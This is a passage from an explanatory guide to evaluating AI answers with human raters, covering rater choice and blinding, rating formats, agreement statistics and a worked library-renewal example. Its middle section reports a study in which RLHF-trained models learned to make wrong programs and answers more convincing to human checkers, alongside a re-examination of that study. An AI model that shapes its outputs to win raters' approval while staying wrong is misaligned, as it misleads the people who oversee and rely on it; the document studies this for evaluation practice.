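- If the assistant can renew items itself, it must not do so until the reader has confirmed both the item and the wish to renew it.

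## Collecting human judgements of answers

Who applies the library's five criteria affects which errors are found. The reader can confirm only what "it" meant. A librarian knows the loan rules but has to infer what the reader wanted. A lay rater hired online knows neither, but usually costs less and can apply a rule shown on the screen.

### Choosing the raters

In specialised fields, "expert" can be too broad a category. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 practising US physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions matched to each physician's specialty. Physicians had originally put the 620 main questions to OpenEvidence, a commercial clinical assistant. OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and its product was one of the four systems. The answers carried no names, but regular users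 might still recognise a familiar style, so the team checked which raters had OpenEvidence accounts and found that about half did. OpenEvidence led in both groups, but by less among physicians without an account. Any evaluation that may draw its raters from a product's customers should make the same check.

In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (2024), Abeysinghe and Circi collected earlier advice on choosing raters. It recommended at least four experts and 10 to 60 of the system's intended users, none of whom had taken part in the conversation. Their own trial of a chatbot for education reports used only one expert and one novice. Their ratings differed noticeably, but with one rater of each kind, we can't tell whether expertise was the reason.

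### What raters see and what to hide

Raters need the context and source text specified in the written standard. For the library, these are the whole chat, the reader's account page and the loan rules.

Studies differ on whether raters should also see a reference answer. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a spreadsheet with the reference answer beside each response. Abeysinghe and Circi let raters consult the source text but withheld the human-written answers. A reference answer gives raters knowledge they lack, but it can also lead them to mark down correct alternatives, such as the advice to press Renew. The library's raters should therefore have the rules in front of them while rating and see the reference answer only in training.

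Raters should not know who or what wrote an answer. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 people to judge news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. All the comments had the same origin, but each group saw a different label. The flawed comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 for logical accuracy with no label, 3.35 when the label named a human author, and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance. Sound comments scored about the same under every label, so the labels mainly affected whether people noticed faults. Participants who saw a label naming a human also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they looked less closely.

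*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) has an unusually thorough protocol. Psychiatrists judged transcripts from two systems without knowing the hypothesis, which system had produced which transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs. The team removed formatting marks and counts of turns and length, and gave each psychiatrist a different random order. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a balanced Latin square, which spreads each model's answers evenly over early and late positions. Its raters worked for roughly 60 hours each, so one model could otherwise have lost marks because its answers came when raters were tired.

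### Practice, repeats and reasons

Before the main round, each psychiatrist scored five pilot transcripts: one poor, two moderate, one good and one ambiguous. The ambiguous one is probably the most useful, since raters who interpret the instructions differently are likely to disagree on it.

Even careful readers need practice at making judgements. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language-technology researchers report their human evaluations. Three contributors trained for three weeks to extract these details from papers. In the last training batch, of five papers, they matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, 69% of questions allowing one choice from a list and 53% of those allowing several. Only around half of the papers analysed included the guidelines given to raters, which readers need in order to know what a score such as 4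 for accuracy meant.

Each rater should judge a few answers twice, to check whether the verdicts match. The repeats should be unannounced and come after enough other items for the rater to have forgotten the answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high inconsistency even among qualified raters comparing complex, good answers. Some of their preferences were not transitive, as when a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Different answers to the same question should go to different raters, because a question is easier to judge the second time.

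Raters should also record their reasons. In the healthcare evaluation *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), raters left a voice note with each rating. These reasons can show that a rater misread the question, but people don't always know why they chose as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. The justification page secretly showed the rejected response 200 times, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

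A safer procedure is for raters to copy out the words that decide each point before they give a verdict, while the answer is still on screen. Someone else can then check the quotation against the rules, which is much harder to do with the rater's impression.

### From general impressions to particular behaviours

In 2020, chatbots that could talk about anything often gave replies that made no sense or were too vague to be interesting. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) therefore asked crowd workers whether replies from Meena, a Google chatbot, and its competitors made sense and were specific. Five workers judged each reply to 1,477 short conversations.

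The first question was whether the reply was sensible, meaning completely reasonable in context. Workers used common sense and failed anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply passed, they judged whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is not a specific reply to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but a remark about Roger Federer is. A reply that was not sensible automatically counted as not specific. The overall score was

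SSA = (percentage sensible + percentage specific) / 2.

To show why workers also needed to judge whether replies were specific, the team built a simple bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. But they called none of the simple bot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT had the higher average across the two measures, 51% to 35%.

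Workers agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Chance-corrected agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues had tried other questions in pilot rounds and found that workers agreed less on more subjective ones.

Neither question is enough to establish correctness. A "no" on sensibleness doesn't show whether the answer is false or irrelevant, and workers relying on common sense will miss errors that can only be found by checking a source. If the library's assistant replied "You can renew the book once you have paid the fine", workers would probably answer "yes" to both questions, though the library has no such rule.

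Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, introduced ABC-Eval, which asks about particular behaviours. Raters go through every chatbot turn and mark whether each of 16 labels applies. Several of the labels concern correctness or relevance:

- **Fact contradiction:** the response invents expert or encyclopaedic knowledge or gets it wrong.
- **Commonsense contradiction:** it misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge.
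- **Self contradiction:** the bot contradicts something it said earlier.
- **Partner contradiction:** it contradicts or misremembers something the user said earlier.
- **Ignore:** it ignores what the user just said.
- **Irrelevant:** it interrupts the topic with unrelated information.

For each group of labels, raters first worked through three practice conversations written by the researchers. After each one, the software showed them where they had gone wrong and why. Raters who made too many mistakes on the third conversation were disqualified from that task.

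Finch and colleagues then compared ABC-Eval with three other methods on 400 conversations with four chatbots. In two of the other methods, raters scored either the whole conversation or each turn from 1 to 5. In the third, they chose between two conversations. A second rater repeated the work on 100 conversations. Raters agreed more on most of ABC-Eval's behaviour labels than on most ratings or choices.

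Many of the labels were also better at distinguishing between chatbots. The label for factual errors showed a statistically significant difference in all six pairings of the four chatbots. Whole-conversation ratings of informativeness showed a difference in two pairs, and pairwise choices in one. For relevance, however, turn-by-turn ratings did as well as the labels or slightly better. The final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for turn-by-turn ratings, 4.4 for pairwise choices and 2.8 for whole-conversation ratings.

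The same study shows why a score for overall quality is a poor substitute for checking facts. The rate of factual errors was a weak predictor of how highly people rated their own conversations with the bots. These were casual chats, and people may care more about accuracy when a mistake could lead to a fine, but an evaluator can't assume that users will notice errors.

### Ratings, choices and criteria

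All three formats remain in use. *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses five-point ratings, Feng, Patel and colleagues use pairwise choices, and *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* combines the two. The three formats support different conclusions about correctness.

| Format | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating, such as accuracy from 1 to 5 | Roughly how good raters think an answer is | Which fault a 3 stands for, or whether two raters mean the same by it |
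| Pairwise choice | Which answer raters prefer, even without a written standard | Whether either answer is right |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Which requirement an answer fails | Faults that no criterion covers |

When Abeysinghe and Circi asked raters for a single rating of correctness, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12, compared with 0.52 for clarity. They also asked which response raters preferred. Raters chose the chatbot's 47% of the time, but this result did not show what to repair.

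Feng, Patel and colleagues summarise pairwise choices as (wins − losses) / comparisons. OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy, but this doesn't measure how many of its answers were accurate. Against GPT-5.5, it won 45.0% of comparisons and lost 14.7%, so about 40% were ties. In a tie, both answers could be right or both could be wrong.

They defend the choice of format by arguing that a rubric assumes in advance what makes an answer good, while a specialist comparing two answers can react to things nobody foresaw. This is a fair objection to using criteria alone, but including a final question on the form about whether anything else is wrong with the answer can address much of it.

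### How raters go wrong

Raters often judge answers by features that are easy to see. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Length seems to have mattered to the physicians too. When Feng, Patel and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which a system's answer was longer, every system had a positive score for accuracy. GPT-5.5, which came last for accuracy, had the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but the physicians rated completeness separately, so length should have affected their accuracy ratings less than it did.

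A rater's confidence is not much help in finding mistakes. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were about equally confident whether or not a comment contained a fallacy.

Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of answers, build an automatic score that imitates those judgements, and train the model to raise the score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training teaches models to make wrong answers convincing.

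For programming, the training rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This stood in for human approval, because a pilot had shown that raters typically tried a program on two or three simple cases. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, drawn from 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice. The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, determined which programs were correct.

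After the model's training, the students' approval of its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student had written.

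In a second task, 35 raters each had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Their error rates also rose, from 40.8% to 48.2% with one training score and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another.

A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with the training. In the passage task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question, and the automatic score did not use the passage. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, and unsurprisingly learned to sound convincing instead. With full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training under one of the two scores raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. For programming, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions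 and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. The re-examination did not repeat the programming experiment or the human judgements.

The figures of 31.3% and 45.7% are therefore good evidence that competent people with ten minutes and working tools can miss many errors, but weaker evidence that ordinary training has an effect this large, especially on current models. The more recent experiments show that raters can also misjudge answers when nobody has trained a model to win their approval. In one experiment, a label saying that a human wrote the text was enough to mislead them.

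Evaluators should test time limits separately. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds per submission, and the main analysis excluded ratings that took less than ten seconds. Whether two minutes is enough depends on the answer and on how much the rater has to look up. During the pilot, evaluators can include convincing answers with known faults and count how many of the faults raters catch at different time limits.

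### An audit of election answers

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used several of these practices in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones an ordinary voter might ask, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim. The team consulted current and former election officials about the wording.

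For the ordinary questions, researchers wrote full answers before anyone coded a response, and checked them against official sources. These included the deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes that a voter would need. A language model first compared each response with this material and noted possible problems. Seven analysts then assigned each response one of four codes, or recorded that the chatbot had declined to answer:

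- **Accurate, specific and clear:** the answer is current and complete for what the voter asked.
- **Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete:** the core is right, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.
- **Outdated:** it presents old dates or rules as current.
- **Verifiably inaccurate:** it contradicts the reference, treats a conditional outcome as automatic or invents a requirement.

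The second code resembles the library's test for omissions, because it also depends on what would happen to someone who relied on the answer. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for most of the difference.

Raters without the reference material would have missed some of these errors. Most of the chatbots said that Arizona voters have five business days after the election to resolve a mismatched signature. That was the rule before, but the limit for 2026 is five calendar days, and nothing in the answer would make a lay reader suspicious.

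Analysts later reviewed 300 answers a second time to check consistency, and compared another 300 side by side in English and Spanish. The methodology does not report how often the consistency check matched the original codes, or whether analysts could see the chatbots' names. If analysts saw the language model's notes before coding, their judgements were not fully independent of the model.

In the audit, a language model rather than a person coded the 600 answers to questions containing false claims. Analysts checked 5% of these, or about 30, and estimated the model's accuracy at 92% to 100%, but 30 answers are too few to be sure of that figure. De la Fuente and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so they treat differences between chatbots as only indicative.

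### A rating form for the library's question

This invented form has one question for each of the library's five criteria and a sixth for anything they miss. The rater sees the chat, the account page and the loan rules, but not the assistant's name or other raters' verdicts. The form has fields for the start and finish times and for whether the rater recognised the assistant. For each question, the rater first copies the words that decide it, then enters yes, no or can't tell.

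Here is a completed form for the reply "You can renew the book once you have paid the fine."

| Question | Deciding words | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the answer address the overdue book? | "renew the book" | Yes |
| 2. Does it say that renewing a late book is possible, or how to find out at once? | "You can renew" | Yes |
| 3. Would a reader who acted on it learn of any reservation before relying on the renewal? | No mention of reservations | No |
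| 4. Does it claim to know whether anyone has reserved this book? | None | No |
| 5. Does it contradict the library's rules? | "once you have paid the fine". Rule: readers may renew before paying. | Yes |
| 6. Is anything else wrong with it? | None | No |

A yes counts in the answer's favour on the first three questions and against it on the last three, so a rater who ticks yes to everything is easy to spot. The form doesn't ask for an overall mark. Evaluators work out the verdict from the written standard, and this reply is wrong under that standard because it fails criteria 3 and 5. If a rater enters "can't tell", a librarian looks at that question before anyone counts the result.

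## Measuring and interpreting disagreement between raters

Suppose two librarians, A and B, each complete the library's rating form for the same 100 answers, and evaluators turn each form into a verdict of correct or incorrect. Eighty answers pass with both librarians, 5 fail with both, 10 pass only with A, and 5 pass only with B. Their raw agreement, the share of answers on which their verdicts match, is 85%.

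That sounds good until one considers how often they would match by luck. A passed 90 answers in all and B passed 85. If they had handed out verdicts at those rates without reading anything, both would have passed 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers and both would have failed 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so they would have agreed on 78%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Write *p*ₒ for raw agreement, *p*ₑ for chance agreement, and *a* and *b* for the shares of answers that A and B pass. Then

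*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Now suppose the same librarians rate a second batch, from an assistant that makes many more mistakes. They again disagree on 15 answers.

| | First batch | Second batch |
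|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 80 | 45 |
| Both say incorrect | 5 | 40 |
| Only A says correct | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Kappa more than doubles because the labels are more evenly balanced, which makes agreement by luck less likely. The difference also reflects how often the librarians agreed on which answers were wrong. In the first batch, both failed only 5 of the 20 answers that at least one of them failed, compared with 40 of 55 in the second. If the point of the evaluation is to find wrong answers, the first result should worry the library, whatever the raw agreement. The first kappa is also more sensitive to a single label. If A had failed one of the 10 answers that only A passed, kappa would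 have risen from 0.32 to 0.38 in the first batch, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 in the second.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha's expected disagreement is calculated from the pooled labels of all raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) lists alpha's practical advantages: it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and suits any kind of scale, so a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha is usually very close to kappa.

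Alpha depends on label rates in the same way. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) all independently labelled the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement in those four was above 85%, but alpha was below 0.45.

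People often translate these numbers into words. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. On their scale, the two librarians' agreement is fair for one assistant and substantial for another. The 0.12 that Abeysinghe and Circi found for correctness is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could mean that their two raters understood correctness very differently, or that nearly all the answers were correct and the raters differed over the few that weren't.

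### When one label is rare

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox, and recommend considering a statistic called Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With *q* for the average share of answers that the two raters pass,

*p*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are balanced, and it shrinks as one label comes to dominate, while Cohen's estimate rises toward 1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports Gwet's argument that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In the librarians' first batch, *q* is 0.875, so Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is 22%, compared with Cohen's 78%, and AC1 is 0.81.

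The choice can matter a great deal with real data. For Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 46 paid annotators graded documents that search systems had retrieved. One question was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need, and annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. On the same answers to that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. (The kappa here is Fleiss' version, for more than two raters.)

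Both figures correspond to raw agreement of about 88%. We can also use them to work out agreement rates for each answer, which are easier to interpret. When one annotator said no, another would also say no about 93% of the time, but when one said yes, another would agree only about 48% of the time. AC1 mostly reflects the easy agreement on "no", so the 48% is more informative about whether annotators could recognise a complete document.

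Evaluators also need separate standards for interpreting AC1. The comparison quoted above, which Gwet co-wrote, applied both statistics to psychiatric diagnoses and described a kappa of 0.565 as moderate and the corresponding AC1 of 0.757 as substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the same verbal scale to both, because their values are not comparable and the scale was made for kappa. Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the four counts alongside their chosen statistic, so that anyone can calculate the others.

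### One rater or a panel

Schmidt and colleagues also had annotators grade each document from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable, so they used the mean of at least three grades, which had a reliability of 0.802.

The second number is an intraclass correlation, not an alpha. It estimates how closely the mean grades from one panel would correlate with those from another panel of the same size. The comparison is still fair, because the intraclass correlation for a single grade was 0.572, almost the same as alpha. If *R* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of *k* raters is

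*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.572, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.80, and the average of five would have 0.87. An evaluation that reports the panel's reliability should therefore not use ratings from one person per answer, as happens when several people rate a trial batch and then divide the remaining answers between them.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with errors that raters share. If none of ten raters knows that renewing a book leaves the fine in place, they will all mark a false answer about fines as correct, and their measured reliability will be high.

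### How physicians disagreed in HealthBench

An agreement statistic measures how much raters disagree but not where the disagreement comes from. The best data on its sources come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models answer health questions, which drew on 262 physicians across 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 largely model-generated conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader decides only whether the response met it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

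OpenAI also released a set of judgements in which several physicians applied the same criterion to the same response. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 judgements, made by 186 physicians using 34 shared criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and random labels assigned at that rate would have differed in about 35% of pairs, so chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.4.

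Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance of the labels, meaning the extent to which "met" and "not met" varied across the whole dataset:

- **The physician** accounted for 2.4%. Few physicians were generally strict or lenient, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.
- **The criterion** accounted for 15.8%, because responses met some criteria more often than others. But it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.
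- **Everything else** came to 81.8%.

The 81.8% of label variance that Borgohain and Mariathas's model leaves unexplained includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the individual case. Borgohain and Mariathas largely treat this variance as noise in the physicians' judgement, but both physicians may have recognised some of those differences. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much is disagreement. Pairs of physicians differed on about 22% of cases, which contributes half of that, 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up around 60% of the label variance, and perhaps a quarter of the unexplained variance is agreement about real differences in quality.

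Few of the measured features helped predict which cases raters would disagree on. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two of the 26 medical specialties, and the length and wording of a response did not help much. Tags recording the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, which other physicians had agreed on, helped somewhat.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
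|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which in this case roughly doubled the rate of disagreement. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when nobody knows the right treatment.

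This is an association. Nobody added the missing facts to a conversation and asked physicians to judge it again, so the study can't show that missing context caused the extra disagreement. Conversations that lack context may also differ in topic, or be graded on criteria that are harder to apply. Even if missing context does cause disagreement, supplying it would leave most disagreements in place, because the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

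The data also can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary ones, because no physician judged the same case twice. Momentary differences could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. In addition, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed there was nearly always no third grade to help show which physician's judgment was unusual.

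### When more than one rating is defensible

Suppose the library's assistant replies, "You can renew it unless it's in demand." For the third question on the form, raters judge whether a reader who acted on the answer would learn of any reservation before relying on the renewal. Some people would take "in demand" to mean that somebody has reserved the book, and others that the book is popular, so a careful rater could defend either a yes or a no.

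Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms hide it through forced choice, which means that raters must pick one option even if they find several reasonable. If ten raters judge the reply about demand and six tick yes, there are at least two explanations. Six may be sure of yes and four sure of no. Or all ten may accept both answers, and six happened to tick yes. Leaving careless mistakes aside,

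share ticking yes = share accepting only yes + *f* × share accepting both,

where *f* is the probability that someone who accepts both will tick yes. The form records only the left-hand side, so nobody can recover the two shares on the right. Forced choice can even make indeterminacy look like consensus. If all ten accept both answers and all give the assistant the benefit of the doubt, the result is ten ticks for yes.

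The remedy is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set. Under the first explanation, 60% of raters would mark only yes and 40% only no, while under the second, everyone would mark both. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices can fully recover raters' views only if the form has a separate option for every combination of answers they might accept. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option meaning "both are reasonable" is enough.

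Forced choices are a particular problem when evaluators use human ratings to choose a judge model. If raters must pick one answer, people who accept both yes and no may usually pick yes, while a model that also accepts both usually picks no. The model then appears to disagree with people, and evaluators may choose a worse model whose forced choices happen to match theirs. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected with response sets, which record every answer a rater accepts.

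The earlier version gives an example of how much a model's measured agreement with people can depend on information that the rating form didn't collect. People had labelled online comments for toxicity, using a form where one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew how many of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decisions as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. Both models are old, but testing a newer one would not supply the missing information about the human raters.

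The library's form needs one more option, "either", for raters who think both yes and no are defensible, as distinct from "can't tell", which means the rater lacks a fact. Some raters will use "either" to avoid a hard decision, so anyone who chooses it should have to give one reason for yes and one for no. Ordinary kappa doesn't allow several marks per question, but *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to cover them. It recommends checking the result for each category separately, since a total can hide the effect of a rare label.

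### Is disagreement error or information?

Evaluators have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as error. They assume that each answer has a correct label, that raters sometimes miss it, and that a vote or an average gets closer to it. This is reasonable for much of what the library needs to know. Whether renewing a book cancels the fine is a matter of fact, for example, so if raters disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong.

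The opposing view is that disagreement can reveal real differences in interpretation, which a majority vote erases. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) traces this view to work on crowdsourcing and extends it to experts. Borgohain and Mariathas give a practical reason for keeping every label, which is that without them nobody can distinguish an AI system that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. A single overall score also hides this disagreement. In three sets of ratings examined in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items, and less than partial consensus on another 3% to 50%.

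Supporters of the second view can point out that different people tend to split over the same items. Nakamura and colleagues gave some of their texts to 165 crowd workers. Pairs of workers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on texts that had already divided the three researchers. Purely random mistakes would not produce this pattern. But difficult texts also cause more mistakes, so the pattern fits both views.

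A better test is to ask what would end the disagreement. If one rater withdraws their verdict after both are shown the relevant loan rule, that rater had made an error. If both know all the facts and still differ, either they are using different standards or the answer allows two verdicts. Most evaluations will contain some of each, so evaluators have to look at individual disagreements before deciding what to do about them.

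### What to do about a split

**The question needs fixing** if raters assumed different facts about the user or the conversation. The library's form, for example, might state at the top whether the reader had signed in. As in the written standard, any added facts should be ones the assistant also had.

**The criterion needs fixing** if raters agree about what the answer contains but classify it differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a case in the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. Three human examiners and three models all noticed the same missing citation, so training them to look harder would not have resolved their disagreement. They disagreed because the marking rules did not specify how many marks to deduct for it. One examiner consistently took a strict reading of the rules, the other two took a generous one, and the models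 took one in between.

Clearer instructions can greatly improve agreement between raters. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their 14 tasks, with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They labelled the same texts both times, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Higher agreement also doesn't mean the new criterion is right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the most disputed parts of a rubric. Judge models then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts didn't increase. Someone who knows what the user needs should therefore approve any change to the rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that raters can agree even when the rubric leaves the verdict open. This can happen when the rubric lists several criteria without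 ranking them and the raters happen to share a preference.

**Training the rater** makes sense when one person repeatedly departs from a standard that others apply without trouble. The HealthBench figures suggest that generally strict or lenient raters will seldom be the main problem. Raters are also easily blamed for an unclear guideline. Hu and colleagues excluded their strictest annotator, but they also had to clarify their guidelines.

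**Adjudication** is suitable when a source can settle the disagreement. A third person reads the words each rater copied out, checks them against the loan rules, and records the verdict and the reason. Evaluators should calculate agreement from the original ratings, because it will always look perfect after adjudication. Adjudication is less suitable when both verdicts are defensible, because it then only adds a third opinion and records it as the official verdict.

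**Report the split** if it survives all of this. Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range instead of forcing a label on every item. If *C* of *N* answers are clearly correct and *U* remain contested, the share of correct answers lies between

*C*/*N* and (*C* + *U*)/*N*.

They advise counting an answer as contested when in doubt. At worst, this makes the range wider than necessary, whereas leaving out a contested answer can make it too narrow.

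Here is how the library might deal with the 15 splits in its first batch.

| Why A and B disagreed | Answers | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assumed that the reader had not signed in | 4 | Add this to the form and rate again | 3 correct, 1 incorrect |
| They disagreed on whether "press Renew" satisfies the third question | 5 | State in the criterion that it does and rate again | 5 correct |
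| A repeatedly missed false statements about fines | 3 | Train A and rate again | 3 incorrect |
| They remembered a loan rule differently | 1 | A third librarian checks the rule | 1 incorrect |
| Both accept either verdict | 2 | Report the split | 2 contested |

Before this work, the library could say only that between 80% and 95% of the answers were correct. Now 88 are correct, 10 are incorrect and 2 remain contested, so the range is 88% to 90%. This range applies only to these 100 answers and assumes that A and B were right about the 85 on which they agreed. The third librarian should also check a random sample of those 85, in case both raters missed the same rule.

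## Scoring answers by machine

The two librarians rated 100 answers and then had to resolve 15 disagreements. An assistant in daily use may give 100 answers in a morning, and each new version needs testing again. Evaluators therefore use programs to score answers. The programs that are cheapest to run compare an answer's words with those of a reference answer, and the most flexible pass the question and answer to another language model.

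### Comparing words with a reference answer

The library's reference answer is "Yes, you can renew an overdue book if nobody else has reserved it." Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This works for dates and names, but it gives 0 to "Late is fine, unless another reader has reserved the book", which means the same as the reference.

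Word overlap gives partial credit. If the reference has *r* words, the answer has *a*, and they share *m*, a common score is

overlap = 2*m* / (*r* + *a*).

The reference has 13 words. The false answer, "No, you can never renew an overdue book", has 8 words and shares 6 with the reference, so it scores 12/21, or 0.57. The good paraphrase has 10 words and shares only "has", "reserved" and "book", so it scores 6/23, or 0.26. Two older metrics also depend on word order. BLEU, designed for translation, counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Neither corrects the ranking here. ROUGE-L still gives the false answer 0.57 and lowers the paraphrase to 0.17.

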